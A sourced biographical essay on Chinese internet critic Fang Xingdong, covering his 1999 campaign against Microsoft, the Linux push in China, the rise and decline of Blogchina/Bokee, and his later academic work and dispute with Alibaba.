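# Fang Xingdong: a career from Internet Lab and Blogchina to Zhejiang University

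## Internet Lab and the campaign against Microsoft, to 2001

Fang Xingdong (方兴东, born 1969) is a Chinese internet critic, entrepreneur and media scholar. He made his name in 1999 by attacking Microsoft's power over Chinese computing, went on to promote blogging in China, and now teaches at Zhejiang University. The main dates of his career are:

- 1991 and 1994: bachelor's and master's degrees from Xi'an Jiaotong University
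- 1999: a book against Microsoft, and the founding of Internet Lab, a research and consulting firm
- 2002: the founding of Blogchina, a blog site that took the name Bokee in July 2005
- 2006: a doctorate from Tsinghua University in Beijing
- 2019: a visiting post at the University of Southern California
- now: professor at Zhejiang University's School of Media and International Culture

Fang comes from Yiwu, in Zhejiang province. After two degrees in Xi'an, he turned to writing about the technology business in Beijing, which paid badly. According to *Blog founder seeks success writ large*, a 2005 South China Morning Post profile, he scraped by at the time on articles criticising Microsoft.

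### Microsoft in China and the Venus plan

Microsoft's Windows operating system dominated Chinese desktops in 1999, and most Chinese users had not paid for it. The New York Times article *Fearing Control by Microsoft, China Backs the Linux System* (2000) cited a Business Software Alliance estimate that as much as 95 per cent of all software in China was pirated, though the alliance, a trade group, had reason to pick a high number. But Wang Xiaodong wrote in *It Is Right To Pirate Software* (1999) that no one raised a hand when he asked an audience at Peking University whether anyone there had never used a pirated program.

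Most Chinese homes had no computer. *Microsoft produces cheap machines for China*, a notice in a library journal, listed 320 million television sets, 40 million video CD players, 11 million PCs and two million internet users in the country. Estimates varied widely. The Register's *Chinese state software company to take on Microsoft* (1999) gave two figures for computer ownership, five per cent of families and one computer per 3,000 people, and presented the second as the better estimate. That figure is hard to reconcile with 11 million PCs in a population of about 1.25 billion.

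Venus was Microsoft's attempt to reach those homes through the television. Bill Gates, the company's chairman, showed it in Shenzhen on 10 March 1999. Microsoft's *Bill Gates Previews Exciting Range of Computing Devices Designed Specifically for China* (1999) describes the plan. Electronics firms would build boxes that ran Windows CE, a compact version of Windows for appliances. Owners would connect the box to a television, add a keyboard and mouse, and use it to browse the web, send e-mail, write documents, play games and watch video CDs, all for less than a fifth of the price of a typical PC. Eight manufacturers backed the project, including the Chinese companies Legend, Haier and BBK, and Microsoft expected a launch in the second half of the year. BBK's president, Duan Yongping, thought the boxes could become as big a business as the video CD.

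During the same trip by Gates, Microsoft promised software and support for Government On-Line, a project to improve government services through the internet. Lombardo (1999), in *Gates Gains Influence By Backing China's Govt Web Project*, called this an apparent move to please Beijing. According to Wikipedia's *Microsoft Venus*, Venus, the product at the centre of the quarrel, never got beyond the prototype stage and petered out less than a year after it was announced.

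### Fang's attack and the founding of Internet Lab

Fang entered the dispute over Microsoft with an article and a book that had nearly the same title. The book is 《起来——挑战微软霸权》, literally "Stand Up: Challenge Microsoft's Hegemony", and the article's title is translated as "Stand Up—Fight Back Against the Tyrannical Hegemonic Power of Microsoft". 起来 ("arise") is the opening word of China's national anthem, and 霸权 ("hegemony") is the usual term in Chinese foreign policy for domination by a great power. A Chinese reader would have seen from the cover that Fang was presenting Microsoft's market share as a matter of national independence.

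The article had found an audience by the summer. On 16 July 1999, in the newspaper Southern Weekend, the commentator Xue Zhaofeng attacked by name both the article and an essay in which Wang Dingding proposed a law against exorbitant profits. Wang Xiaodong quoted Xue as saying that people who want to steal and still look innocent have to talk nonsense.

The extent of the book's influence is harder to establish. The largest claim, that it was "the only book" chosen as one of the hundred most influential for Chinese people in the twentieth century, comes from Fang's own Zhejiang University profile. This presumably means the only book about the internet, or the only one of Fang's own. Foreign reporters took less notice. Neither the New York Times report of July 2000 nor an Associated Press report that September, which the Nevada business paper NNBW ran as *Microsoft faces off against nationalist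 fervor in China*, mentions Fang. Both instead discuss *Up Against the Wind*, in which Wu Shihong (also known as Juliet Wu), formerly Microsoft's general manager in China, portrayed the company as arrogant.

In 1999 Fang also founded Internet Lab (互联网实验室), a firm that did research and consulting on the internet industry. Its English names have included Chinalabs and CyberLabs. He was now campaigning publicly against Microsoft while consulting for the industry in which Microsoft's rivals worked, which would cause disputes over the firm's research much later.

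### Monopoly, price, security and national industry

Fang's slogan drew together complaints that many other people were making, often in more detail.

The monopoly argument was the closest to his title. Ni Guangnan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made it against Venus in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Tech Monitor reported that Ni feared Microsoft would use Windows CE to dominate information appliances as it already dominated PCs. He pointed to the United States, where Microsoft was investing $5 billion in the telephone company AT&T, which could put Windows CE into as many as 10 million set-top boxes. He wanted an antitrust law and a Chinese operating system. An early lead in operating systems reinforces itself, because people buy the system that runs the programs they need and programmers write for the system that people have bought. By September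 2000 a US federal judge had found that Microsoft abused its monopoly, and the Justice Department wanted to break the company up. But Ni's argument against Venus was based on a forecast, because Microsoft had no position in Chinese living rooms yet. Chinese manufacturers had also joined the project willingly.

Price was the complaint that affected ordinary users, although many of them did not pay for their software. The Associated Press reported that the latest version of Windows cost $242 in China, where annual incomes averaged $600. Wu and other critics argued that such prices forced people to buy pirated copies. Liu Dongli, an internet entrepreneur in Fujian, sued Microsoft for unfair pricing after paying $241 for Windows 98, but withdrew the suit after learning that the company charged no more in China than elsewhere. Microsoft had therefore not singled China out, but its standard price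 still equaled nearly five months' average income there.

The security argument against Microsoft was that it did not publish the source code of Windows, so Chinese users could not check what the system did. Some critics warned of hidden openings, or back doors, that might let the United States read Chinese networks or shut them down in wartime. In 1999 a cryptographer at a Canadian software firm found an item in Windows labelled NSAKey, and the initials matched those of the US National Security Agency. Microsoft called it innocuous, and by July 2000 nobody had found evidence to the contrary. Liu Bo, a former Microsoft executive who by then ran a rival company, told the New York Times that "no one can guarantee that Windows does not have back doors". He had an interest in saying so, but he was right that outsiders could not verify this, and the security argument did not depend on a back door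 actually existing.

Microsoft's critics agreed least on the case for national industry. The Chinese government had spent more than a decade trying to develop its own operating system and could not keep up. Chinese software companies blamed piracy. They said Microsoft could live on its income from rich countries, while they had only the Chinese market to pay their salaries. Wang Xiaodong rejected this argument. He wrote that India's weak copyright protection had not stopped its programmers from selling abroad, and that Taiwan had built a strong computer industry after years of copying. He thought pirated software had created China's computer users, and that a real crackdown would leave local firms with fewer customers. His conclusion was awkward for Fang's side, because Wang had set out to rebut Xue but found Gates "much more tolerant than our own software companies".

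### Linux as the alternative

Open source software has code that anyone may read, change and redistribute. The best-known example is Linux, an operating system that Linus Torvalds began in 1991 as a student in Finland. Volunteers around the world improve it over the internet, and its license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share their changes.

Linux seemed to answer every complaint of Microsoft's critics in China. No company owned it, and a copy cost about $7. Chinese engineers could inspect the code for backdoors and build a national system on it instead of starting from scratch. Chen Chong, a deputy minister of information industries, told the New York Times that with Linux "we can control the security". Penni, in *Raise the Red Flag Linux*, added that open code would be a good way for young Chinese programmers to learn. Some foreign developers worried that China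 would change Linux and keep the result closed.

Fang's role was advocacy, while others provided the engineering and money. On 10 August 1999 the software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University's Founder Group and the American computer maker Compaq presented Red Flag Linux, a Chinese-language system, according to a Chinese press report that Gang Wang (1999) translated in *RedFlag Linux OS with Chinese platform*. Internet Lab was not among the hosts. The company that grew out of the project had the backing of Jiang Mianheng, son of President Jiang Zemin, and in May 2000 it hired Liu Bo away from Microsoft. Great Wall, one of China's biggest PC makers, shipped 200,000 desktop computers with Linux. Its marketing chief, Ma Li, said the company was answering "the call of the government".

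The government's own position was less clear. The Yangcheng Evening News quoted unnamed officials as saying that important ministries would use Red Flag instead of Windows 2000, and foreign outlets reported a ban. According to InternetNews' *Beijing Allegedly Dumps Windows 2000 for Linux*, Microsoft replied that it had received no notice of any such decision and that several agencies were already testing the new Windows. The minister of information industry, Wu Jichuan, also dismissed the story. A commentary excerpted in Linux Today's *More on Linux vs. Microsoft in China* noted that the Yangcheng Evening News was a far less authoritative voice of the government than the People's Daily. Windows 2000 went on sale in China that spring.

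### Microsoft's reply and the charge of nationalism

Michael Rawding, Microsoft's regional director, called the security fears nonsense. He said the company had shared product information with the government, and he believed this was why officials had let the Windows 2000 launch go ahead. He doubted that Linux was ready for serious work, because a business needs somebody to call when a system fails, and he had yet to see an organisation trust it with critical tasks. He found the motives behind Wu Shihong's book "inherently suspect". Microsoft said its sales in China had risen 80 per cent in 1999. It also tried to improve its reputation through a research laboratory in Beijing. Linux Today's *Microsoft's Man in Beijing* presents the laboratory's head, Kai-Fu Lee, as a goodwill ambassador for a firm that many Chinese regarded as a greedy imperialist.

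That last phrase points to the main objection to the campaign, that it drew its force from wounded national feeling and had little to do with economics. A good deal of evidence supports this. The Chinese version of Windows 95, which Microsoft had written with programmers in Taiwan, displayed the phrase "Communist bandits" and urged users to "take back the mainland". On 7 May 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Within a month Microsoft sued a Chinese company, Yadu, over pirated software, and the local press cast the case as a foreign giant bullying a small Chinese firm. A court dismissed the suit because Microsoft had not shown that the people caught with the copies worked for Yadu. A surviving Blogchina post, *【立此存照】比尔·盖茨在《财富》杂志鼓励中国人盗版的言论* ("For the record: Bill Gates's remarks in Fortune encouraging Chinese people to pirate"), recounts the affair and includes the view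 of an analyst at the consultancy Gartner that tactics normal in the United States looked too aggressive in China.

Fang's title appealed to this mood, and the timing surely helped him. Anger over Belgrade explains why an attack on an American company found readers in the summer of 1999, but it is no reason to reject Ni's point about dominance spreading from one market to the next, which a patriot and an American antitrust lawyer could both accept.

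### What happened on the desktop

In July 2000, Liu Bo predicted that Linux would run half of China's servers and up to a third of its desktop computers by the end of 2001. The research firm IDC had found Linux on less than 3 per cent of servers shipped to China in 1999, though that count did not include free downloads. The desktop prediction soon failed. In March 2001, Bloomberg visited a computer shop in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, where a salesman, Yu Kai, supported using Chinese software to break Microsoft's dominance but did not know how it worked. Webster (2001) shared the story with Linux enthusiasts in *Linux Challenge to Microsoft's Grip in China Finds Few Takers*.

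Great Wall, Legend and two other manufacturers, which together held 60 per cent of the Chinese PC market, then agreed to install Windows XP on their home computers, according to Tsinghua University's *Alliance against software piracy boots up*. Great Wall had earlier shipped 200,000 Linux machines at the government's urging. Chen Chong, who had spoken in favour of Linux the year before Windows XP came out, welcomed the deal as good for fair competition.

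Linux had been at a disadvantage because many widely used programs ran best or only on Windows, which gave Windows the self-reinforcing lead that the monopoly argument describes. Piracy also removed Linux's price advantage. Windows cost $242 legally, but street stalls sold pirated copies for the same price as Linux, and sometimes for less because Linux took more disks. In remarks quoted by Salon (2007), Gates said piracy made it easier for Microsoft to compete with Linux because buyers could get "the real thing" for the same money. By then Windows ran on an estimated 90 per cent of China's 120 million PCs. Microsoft had also cut its prices and was selling students a package of Windows and Office for $3.

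The security argument lasted longer, because the state could act on it when buying software. In August 2003 Chinese newspapers reported that ministries would have to choose domestic Linux-based software at their next upgrade, although IEEE Spectrum's *Microsoft Suffers Chinese Triple Whammy* also cited Gartner data that put corporate use of Linux in China at 19 per cent, the lowest in Asia. Microsoft agreed to let Beijing see its source code, according to Newsweek's *微软的文化大革命* ("Microsoft's Cultural Revolution"). The matter was still unsettled in 2024, when The Wall Street Journal's *China Intensifies Push to 'Delete America' From Its Technology* described a directive called Document 79, aimed at foreign suppliers of business software, and reported that Microsoft and Oracle were losing ground in China.

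## Blogchina and Bokee, 2002 to 2009

By his own account, Fang's quarrel with Microsoft led him into blogging. In July 2002 he found that several websites, including the portal Sina, had removed his articles criticising the company. He blamed commercial pressure and lost faith in the internet until a friend introduced him to blogs, personal online journals that need no editor's approval. China Daily reported this story in *Chinese blogs ready to rumble amid expectations* (2005). In August 2002 Fang and his business partner, Wang Junxiu, started Blogchina, and Fang wrote a long declaration on behalf of Chinese bloggers to promote the medium.

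Fang started Blogchina because other people had removed his articles. At first the site hosted no blogs. According to Global Voices' *Chinese Blogger's criticism over Bokee.com* (2005), it resembled a research centre with a section of columns, most of which came from other websites. Some writers became Blogchina columnists without knowing it. Copying was common on the Chinese internet at the time, but some of the copied columns came from blogs under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a text on certain conditions. Blogchina often left out the author's name and the link to the original, and bloggers were angry that Fang had taken their work.

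It is unclear when Blogchina began hosting blogs. Goldkorn, in *China's Internet*, writes that Li Li, a magazine journalist in Guangzhou, began a diary of her sex life on Blogchina on 19 June 2003 under the name Muzi Mei. Global Voices reports that Blogchina copied the diary from elsewhere, and its rival BlogCN is also credited with hosting her. If Goldkorn is right, Blogchina was hosting blogs by the middle of 2003, a year before it had any employees. All these accounts agree that the diary made blogs famous. Global Voices puts Blogchina's resulting traffic at ten million or more visitors a day. That seems too high, since China had only 67 million internet users in late 2002 and just over 90 million two years later, according to Xiao (2004) in *A 'blog' revolution sweeps across China*.

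### The word "boke" and the first bloggers

Boke (博客) imitates the sound of "blog". Its first character suggests wide learning and its second means "guest", so the word can also mean a knowledgeable person. To Goldkorn, it also sounds like heike, the Chinese word for "hacker". Weibo, the name for services like Twitter, comes from boke and is short for "microblog".

Most English-language reports say that Fang invented the word *boke*, including China Daily's *China's leading blogger has NASDAQ ambitions* and *Real Name Registration for Blogs* (2006), an article from the state news agency Xinhua that also calls him China's "godfather of blogging". Both articles quote Fang at length and may be repeating what he told them. Goldkorn credits the company in one passage and Fang in another. Wang co-founded the company, so some of the credit could be his. Global Voices says only that Blogchina "adopted"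 the term. Hu Yong's *博客在中国* ("Blogs in China", 2005), a history written while these events were still recent, uses *boke* throughout but credits nobody with it and does not mention Fang. Blogchina very probably made the word popular, and Fang or Wang probably coined it.

Some bloggers disliked the word "boke". In 2004 Isaac Mao, an internet entrepreneur, started a campaign called "I am not boke" and proposed "wangzhi", a literal translation of "web log", instead. His supporters also objected to Blogchina itself, which they thought had misunderstood blogging and was spoiling its culture.

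Mao also has a strong claim to have come first. He published his first post on 5 August 2002, the month Blogchina opened, so Fang was at most a few days ahead of him. Fang issued a declaration, while Mao, in a recollection carried by China Digital Times, said he kept his blog's address from old friends and family in case the venture failed. Mao soon began promoting blogging too, and with Zheng Yunsheng he founded CNBlog, which Xiao calls China's first online forum about blogging. Several of its members went on to build the software that Chinese bloggers used. In October 2002 CNBlog published an appeal for thousands of Chinese bloggers. According to Deutsche Welle's *Hope in dialogue* (2009), there were fewer than 1,000 at the time and about 100,000 a year later.

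BlogCN opened in Hangzhou in November 2002 and offered free blogs to anyone. Hu calls it the largest Chinese host, with 2.5 million blogs in 2005, many by young women writing about their moods. Bokee had about 2 million accounts in the summer of 2005 but far more traffic, which is why publications could call either company the country's biggest.

Fang says he discovered blogs in 2002, which contradicts China Daily's claim that he was already blogging in the late 1990s. He was writing online commentary then, not a blog. In his history, Hu credits Muzi Mei and the women who became famous online after her with bringing blogging to the Chinese public, which weakens the idea that a promoter such as Fang or Mao did so. Hu finds this an astonishing way for a medium to win acceptance.

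### The money

Blogchina became a business in 2004 with US$500,000 of seed capital. The South China Morning Post names the investment group Softbank as the only source, while China Daily adds Shanda, a Chinese online games company. A second South China Morning Post article, *Speaking English can talk up financing*, includes an interview with Jing Huang, Softbank's head of China operations, and also mentions only Softbank. This supports the account of Softbank as the sole investor, though a newspaper could easily leave out a smaller partner.

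Fang and Wang hired their first employee in June 2004. A year later they had 210 and were adding about 50 a month, according to the newspaper's profile, excerpted in Jain's *China Blogging*. In early 2005 they bought Blogdriver, a competing host that Chinese founders had set up in the United States for users in China. In July the site became Bokee, in preparation for a second round of investment.

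Representatives of at least six venture capital firms visited the company, which was up five flights of stairs in a dilapidated building outside Beijing's fourth ring road. In July the South China Morning Post reported that six firms were expected to invest US$10 million. The money arrived in September. In December China Daily reported that it had come from five investors: three American firms, the Hong Kong-based Softbank Investment International and one mainland investor. The following May China Daily gave the number as four. Four or five is more likely than six, because the July report appeared before the deal was complete.

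Huang said openly that he liked founders who presented in Chinese because their companies were cheaper. People in the industry thought Fang could have raised four times as much, or US$40 million, if he had spoken English. His company's revenue in 2004 was about US$247,000.

### What the 2005 plan required

Fang wanted Bokee to overtake Sina and Sohu, China's largest portals, in influence and visitors. He planned for the company to break even by the end of 2005 and to list on NASDAQ by the end of 2006, at a value of more than US$1 billion. Hu gives 2008 as the target year for the listing, but in late November 2005 Fang was still saying 2006.

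In the summer of 2005, Fang told reporters that Bokee had about 2 million accounts, some 400,000 of which posted at least once a month. He put its 2004 revenue at 2 million yuan, with about 60 per cent coming from advertisers such as Nokia and Samsung and the rest from blog services for mobile phones. Sina's revenue that year was US$200 million, roughly 800 times as much.

The price of the second round implies that Bokee was worth more than US$33 million, perhaps US$40 million or US$50 million. Venture funds would own 30 per cent of the company after the round. If the new investors had received all of that share for their US$10 million, Bokee would have been worth US$33 million, but Softbank already held part of it.

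| | Starting point | Target | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | 2 million yuan (2004) | 30 million yuan (2005) | 15 times |
| Accounts | 2 million (mid-2005) | 10 or 20 million (end of 2005) | 5 or 10 times |
| Value of the company | at least US$33 million (2005) | over US$1 billion (end of 2006) | up to 30 times |

The South China Morning Post reported a forecast of 10 million accounts, while China Daily reported one of 20 million. China Daily's forecast was four times the number of Chinese bloggers it gave in the same article.

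Even if Bokee had met its revenue target, it would have been far from a US$1 billion valuation. The target of 30 million yuan was about US$3.7 million, so investors would have had to pay 270 times annual revenue. At ten times revenue, already a high price, Bokee would have needed to take in US$100 million a year, half of Sina's revenue. A US$1 billion valuation also came to US$500 for each account that existed in mid-2005, or US$2,500 for each person who posted every month. The venture funds still had reason to hope, because the 30 per cent stake they had bought for US$10.5 million would have been worth US$300 million.

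The case for the plan was that traffic would bring in money later. Jim Sun, a technology analyst at Evolution Securities in Shanghai, told China Daily that visitor numbers and loyalty were the main signs of future success for such a young business. Bokee did well on those measures, with the ranking service Alexa placing it 124th in the world and BlogCN around 500th.

To make money, Bokee planned to sell virtual flower pots and animated pets as decorations for blogs, and to let bloggers charge their readers in a virtual currency, of which Bokee would keep 20 per cent. Fang took the model from Cyworld, a Korean site. In early 2006 Bokee began a mobile service with China Mobile for six yuan a month. At that price, bringing in 30 million yuan a year would have required about 417,000 subscribers, slightly more than the number of people who had posted monthly the summer before.

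User numbers rose quickly, but more slowly than Fang had forecast. In early December 2005 he reported about five million registered users, half of his lower forecast, according to Writers Write's *Blog Use Soaring in China* (2005). By February 2006 there were 11 million, Bokee's chief strategist, Zhang Xiaorong, told Knowledge at Wharton, but still only 20 per cent were active. The company also had not reached its goal of breaking even. Zhang said that Bokee could be profitable immediately if it stopped investing, but that the time for profit had not come.

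### Censorship and real names

A Chinese blog host also needed the government's tolerance. Hu reports that in March 2004 the authorities briefly closed BlogCN, Blogbus and Blogdriver over what users had written. Afterwards Chinese hosts installed filtering software and employed staff to cut or delete posts. Bokee worked under the same conditions, and its record is mixed.

On 15 August 2005 Li Datong, an editor at the China Youth Daily, posted a letter on the newspaper's internal computer system attacking a plan to cut reporters' pay when their articles displeased officials. Copies spread across the internet within hours. *The Click That Broke a Government's Grip* (Pan, 2006) reports that officials telephoned the big websites that afternoon and told them to delete the letter. Bokee featured it at 11 that night. Pan's account suggests that officials had not yet called Bokee, so its editors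 may have taken advantage of the delay without defying an order. The newspaper dropped the pay plan soon afterwards.

Bokee treated the writer Wang Yi less well. Propaganda officials had barred him from state media in 2004, and in late 2005 the blog host Tianya shut down his blog. He moved it to Blogchina, which also shut it down. CECC's *Media Summary* (2006), from a US congressional commission on China, reports that the company agreed to restore the blog after he threatened to sue. The company could evidently reverse such a decision under enough pressure from a user, but few users would have had his prominence.

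By the spring of 2006 Bokee was helping to organise the industry's cooperation with the state. In April it sponsored a seminar with the Internet Society of China, a body under the Ministry of Information Industry, at which 19 websites signed a pact of self-discipline. According to Goldkorn, Fang said in a speech that October that the market had brought Chinese blogging this far but that from now on "the hand of the government will play the biggest role". He may have meant this as a warning or simply as a description. He still opposed the society's next proposal.

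The Internet Society wanted bloggers to register with their real names and identity card numbers, though they could still write under pseudonyms. Supporters said this would curb libel and online mobs. Fang attacked the idea in a blog post, which China Digital Times translated in part. He argued that an unreasonable system would make users feel insecure and drive them to foreign hosts, and said it could be the greatest mistake in the history of the Chinese internet.

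He also had a financial reason. He told Xinhua that checking one name with the police cost five yuan, so checking Bokee's 10 million bloggers would cost 50 million yuan. That was 25 times the company's 2004 revenue and well above its revenue forecast for 2005.

China could block foreign blog hosts one at a time, which weakened Fang's argument that users would leave for them unless the country closed its internet completely. It had already blocked several, including Blogger in 2003 and TypePad in 2005, and Microsoft's blog service checked Chinese posts for words such as "democracy".

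Fang, who later supported cyber sovereignty, objected to the method and its cost rather than defending anonymity as such. He said the police did not need a register because they could already trace abusive writers through their IP addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet. He asked for public hearings before any decision. In the same Xinhua article, Yang Fengchun of Peking University went further and argued that people sometimes need anonymity to tell the truth.

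The proposal ended in a compromise in August 2007, when the Internet Society issued a pledge that "encouraged" real-name registration without requiring it, and at least ten large blog hosts agreed to sign, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *China Bloggers Should Use Real Names* (2007). Bokee therefore avoided a compulsory bill of 50 million yuan, but by then it had more serious problems.

### The decline

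Sina opened its own blog service in October 2005, a month after Bokee received its US$10 million. It invited celebrities to write and paid some of them. The actress Xu Jinglei drew more than 10 million hits in 168 days and became China's most popular blogger. Microsoft brought in users from its messaging program, and Tencent, the company behind the messaging service QQ, was already the most popular blog host by December. Global Voices' *Chinese Blogosphere* noted at the end of the year that these companies and Sohu were steadily gaining market share.

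These competitors did not need to make money from blogs. Chen Tong, who ran Sina's service, said the company had introduced celebrity blogs to bring visitors to the portal and had never considered their commercial use. He doubted that blog hosts could soon make money from advertising. Sina could therefore give blogs away as promotion, while Bokee hoped to build a billion-dollar company on them. Knowledge at Wharton found that nearly all Chinese blogging sites were losing money in early 2006, so the difficulty was industry-wide and not just a result of Fang's management.

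Bokee tried to compete for the mass audience. It had presented itself as a site for elite writers, but after it changed its name, Hu writes, it added a great deal of entertainment and lifestyle material. It hired Muzi Mei as a marketing manager and courted other women who, like her, were famous mainly on the internet, whereas Sina had film stars. It also ran an event based on a television singing contest. Some early bloggers protested that commerce would destroy the free spirit of blogging.

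In December 2005 the company was also laying off about 100 people, a quarter of its workforce, according to Techdirt's *Chinese Blog Bubble Popped Before It Began?* (2005). It had grown from 210 employees to about 400 in five months. Techdirt, which had mocked the billion-dollar valuation that summer, described the company's explanation as an admission that blogging in China might be a smaller business than it had thought. On 21 November Fang had told an interviewer that blogs would overtake traditional websites that year.

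While Bokee was growing, Fang named two weaknesses of Chinese blogging. He said in 2005 that only two in five users updated their blogs regularly, and a year later he warned that real-name rules would drive users abroad. Low activity explains a fair part of Bokee's troubles, because inactive accounts bring neither readers nor advertisers. But real-name rules cannot explain the layoffs, which came ten months before the dispute over registration.

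Kevin Wen, the Blogdriver co-founder who had joined the company when it bought Blogdriver, left in 2007 to start an online retailer. Wang Junxiu, an outspoken critic of internet censorship, later served as chief executive, a post Fang had held in 2005. In October 2008 Bokee announced that it would turn its two main sites into separate businesses. Rumours followed that a company listed on the mainland stock market was about to take control. Fang denied them and said he was still negotiating with foreign venture funds, according to Marbridge Consulting's *Bokee Denies Domestic Investment Rumor* (2008). The site still claimed 1.2 million logins a day in late 2008, according to Tai's *The Rise of the Chinese Blogosphere* (2010), but TechNode reported that the Beijing headquarters closed in 2009.

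Wen said in 2014 that a company like Blogchina has to find a working business model by trial and error, which is slow and painful, and that its investors' unrealistic expectations left it no time to do so. The speed of the hiring and the cuts supports his explanation. But Fang shared those expectations. He had announced the NASDAQ listing and the billion-dollar value to the press in July 2005, two months before most of the money arrived.

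## Internet history, university posts and writing on AI

Fang finished a doctorate in journalism and communication at Tsinghua University in 2006, the year he had planned to list Bokee on NASDAQ. He later held postdoctoral positions at Zhejiang University and the State Information Center, a government research body in Beijing. He continued consulting after he became an academic. In November 2020 he was running both a university institute and Internet Lab, so doubts about who paid for the firm's research also affect his standing as a scholar.

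### University posts

A November 2020 profile on the Chinese website of the Global Times, a state newspaper that also publishes Fang's columns, is the clearest record of his posts up to then. It describes him as director of the Institute of Internet and Society at the Communication University of Zhejiang (浙江传媒学院) and a former dean of the Cheung Kong School of Journalism and Communication at Shantou University, in Guangdong province. In 2019 he was a visiting scholar at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School.

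The Communication University of Zhejiang, in Hangzhou, is easy to confuse in English with the better-known Communication University of China in Beijing, which has a different Chinese name (中国传媒大学). The byline of a column Fang wrote the same month also lists the Hangzhou university, and there is no good evidence that he ever held a post at the Beijing one.

He moved to Zhejiang University, also in Hangzhou, sometime between late 2020 and early 2023. His page there lists him as a professor and doctoral supervisor at the School of Media and International Culture, deputy director of the Integrated Media Research Center and chief expert of the Institute of Social Governance. He is also deputy chairman of the university's committee of the China Association for Promoting Democracy, one of the eight small parties that China permits under the Communist Party's leadership. He is a vice-president of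 the committee on museums and the communication of history in the national association for the history of journalism.

### The Oral History of the Internet

Fang's main work as a historian is the Oral History of the Internet (OHI), a collection of recorded interviews with people who built the internet. In the byline of his 2020 column, he listed his role as its initiator before his university post. Some of the material has been published as a series of books. In 2021 Zhejiang University's media school took interviews to the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. According to IGF (2021), the school's booth used them to show how the internet spread around the world from the 1960s to the 2020s.

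The Chinese state helps to fund this work through the National Social Science Fund. Fang is chief expert, or lead investigator, on one of the fund's "major projects", titled in translation "An oral history of the course, laws and trends of fifty years of the global internet". The fifty years presumably run from 1969, when American researchers connected the first computers of the ARPANET, the internet's main forerunner.

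Interviews alone are not enough to support that title. An engineer can explain why a team chose one design over another, who objected and what people feared. Such details are seldom written down, and many of the pioneers are now old or dead, so the interviews are urgent. But to find "laws" of the internet's development, a historian has to compare cases, including networks that failed and people who gave up.

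Memory is the other difficulty. *Five perspectives on interviewing* (Bärwolff, Russell and colleagues, 2011) compares the methods of five people who had interviewed computing pioneers, and discusses accuracy separately from how memory changes over time. One of the five, David Walden, had worked on the ARPANET and wrote about how his own memory had changed. Someone who has told a story for forty years may remember the last telling better than the event. Participants also tend to recall their own part most vividly, which makes interviews weak evidence of who did something first.

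Fang's account of turning to blogs after Sina removed his articles is very good evidence of why he started Blogchina. It is much weaker evidence of why Sina removed the articles, because Fang did not make that decision. An editor at Sina might know, but an email from the time would be better evidence. Similarly, people could disagree in honest interviews about who coined *boke*, while a dated web page might settle the question.

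Fang is also an unusual interviewer because he took part in the history he is recording. This probably gives him access to people other academics cannot reach, and he knows what to ask. But some of the Chinese founders he might interview were his competitors, investors or clients. Other historians can allow for these ties if they have the full recordings and not just edited books.

Whom Fang interviews matters as much as how he questions them. *中国互联网历史研究的面向与路径* ("Directions and approaches in the study of Chinese internet history"), a survey of the field, finds three faults in histories of the Chinese internet business: they rarely compare China with other countries, they give too much space to business elites and successful companies, and they overstate the role of commerce. It recommends writing about entrepreneurs who failed and letting ordinary users record their own memories. OHI's international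 scope partly corrects the first fault, but its focus on pioneers is likely to repeat the second. Fang could help to correct this, since few people are better placed to give a full account of a Chinese internet company that failed.

### WeChat and platform monopoly

According to the Global Times profile, Fang has produced more than 70 papers in leading Chinese journals, 30 books and over 10 million characters of writing on the internet. If he began in the mid-1990s, the last figure averages more than 1,000 characters a day over 25 years, a possible rate for a busy columnist.

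The profile also calls his *微信传播机制与治理问题研究* ("Research on WeChat's communication mechanism and governance") the most cited Chinese paper in journalism and communication of the previous ten years, and his university page repeats the claim. Neither names the database or the date of the count, and either could change the ranking. The paper may well have been very widely cited, because it dealt early with a problem that blogs had not posed. Anyone could read a blog post, including a censor or a person it libelled, but much of what people share on WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, goes to friends and closed groups. A rumour can spread widely there without appearing in public, and Tencent can stop it only by inspecting private conversations.

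Fang's work on platform monopoly continues his 1999 campaign with new targets. By the 2010s Chinese companies dominated the country's internet, and he turned his attention to what he calls "super platforms". China's Anti-Monopoly Law took effect in August 2008, but for the next twelve years regulators did not publicly penalise any Chinese internet company under it. Anyone who wanted action against a platform first had to persuade officials to use the law.

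### The dispute with Alibaba

In November 2017 this work brought Internet Lab into a dispute between China's two largest online retailers. Merchants and commentators accused Alibaba of making sellers choose between its Tmall site and JD.com, a practice known in Chinese as "choose one out of two". Tmall had 80 per cent of online clothing sales and JD.com had 10 per cent, so a clothing brand forced to choose could hardly leave Tmall.

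Alibaba said the accusations came from an organised campaign. On 22 November its legal adviser counted 9,700 hostile articles from some 500 social media accounts, with about 4,600 of the articles on forced choice. Over the next two days an anonymous Weibo user described two alleged contracts between JD.com and Internet Lab. According to The Drum's *Alibaba accuses rival of launching 'organised attacks' before Singles Day* (2017), one was worth 2 million yuan and covered three reports and papers and three seminars, all meant to press the government to investigate Tmall as a monopoly. The other was worth 600,000 yuan and covered a report, two papers and a seminar on monopoly and the governance of e-commerce platforms. Alibaba then accused Fang of using Internet Lab to sell made-to-order research and public relations while presenting it as an independent research body.

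Fang replied on Weibo that his company had never signed the contracts and would keep studying competition in e-commerce. JD.com's lawyers denied any association with Internet Lab. The South China Morning Post reported both denials in *Alibaba and JD in a war of words via lawyers*, and added that nobody could independently verify the contracts. That caveat counts in Fang's favour because Alibaba owns the newspaper.

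The anonymous user's main evidence was that Internet Lab had published a report on forced choice after the supposed signing. This proves little, because a firm whose founder had been attacking monopolies since 1999 might have written such a report without payment from JD.com.

That December, Alibaba said the authorities were investigating. By then its lawyer was describing a different operation, "Project 701", in which public relations firms allegedly hired writers and registered accounts with purchased personal data. Yicai Global's *Authorities Are Investigating Mass Defamation of Alibaba* mentions neither Fang nor Internet Lab in connection with it. JD.com again denied working with others to spread rumours.

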